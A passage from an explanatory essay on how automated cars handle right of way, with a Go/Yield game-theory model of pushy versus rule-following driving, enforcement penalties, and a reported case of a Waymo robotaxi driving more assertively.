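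Refusing to adapt can be worse, however. In one of Fang and colleagues' simulated examples, a planner with fixed weights kept an automated car moving at 10 metres per second because that was best for the traffic as a whole. A selfish driver kept accelerating too, and the two collided. With adaptive weights and the same starting positions, the automated cars slowed down and every car got across. Letting a selfish driver through delays one car, but the other can still move.

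The Go/Yield game gives a rough idea of how far exploitation could spread. Suppose most cars follow a common order but back down if the other car goes anyway, while a share $e$ of cars always go. Two rule-followers average −1.5 each. A pushy car gets 0 against a rule-follower, who gets −3, and two pushy cars get −20 each. The average payoffs are therefore

$$\text{pushy: } -20e, \qquad \text{rule-following: } -1.5 - 1.5e.$$

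Pushing benefits a car only until about 8 per cent of cars do it. At that point every car averages −1.6, barely worse than if every car followed the rules.

This limit depends on pushy cars losing points when they meet each other. Automated cars have safety controllers, so two pushy ones may brake to a standstill and lose only 5 points each. Pushing is then advantageous until 43 per cent of cars do it. At that point, almost one encounter in five ends in a standstill, and the average payoff falls to −2.1. Good emergency braking also makes pushing more attractive, because it reduces the loss when two pushy cars meet.

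A car that goes when it should have yielded gains 3 points against a rule-follower, so an expected penalty of more than 3 points per violation would make violations unprofitable, however rare they are. Robotaxis' cameras could provide the evidence.

A car can also yield when it should and hold its course when it has priority. This would work well against the probing planner of Qi, Aori and colleagues, which goes first if the other driver gives way and can otherwise fall in behind. The planner did this without a collision in the merging tests, even though half of the drivers were aggressive. But holding course is safe only if the other car stops, so the car with priority must still be able to brake in case it doesn't.

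Some robotaxis seem to have become less accommodating. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes one in San Francisco that accelerated through a four-way stop alongside the car next to it to avoid waiting its turn. It also mentions a passenger who until recently had avoided taking Waymos downtown because they were not agile enough. More assertive driving may well help a robotaxi among people who would otherwise never let it in, but when two robotaxis that have both become more assertive for this reason meet, one still has to give way.
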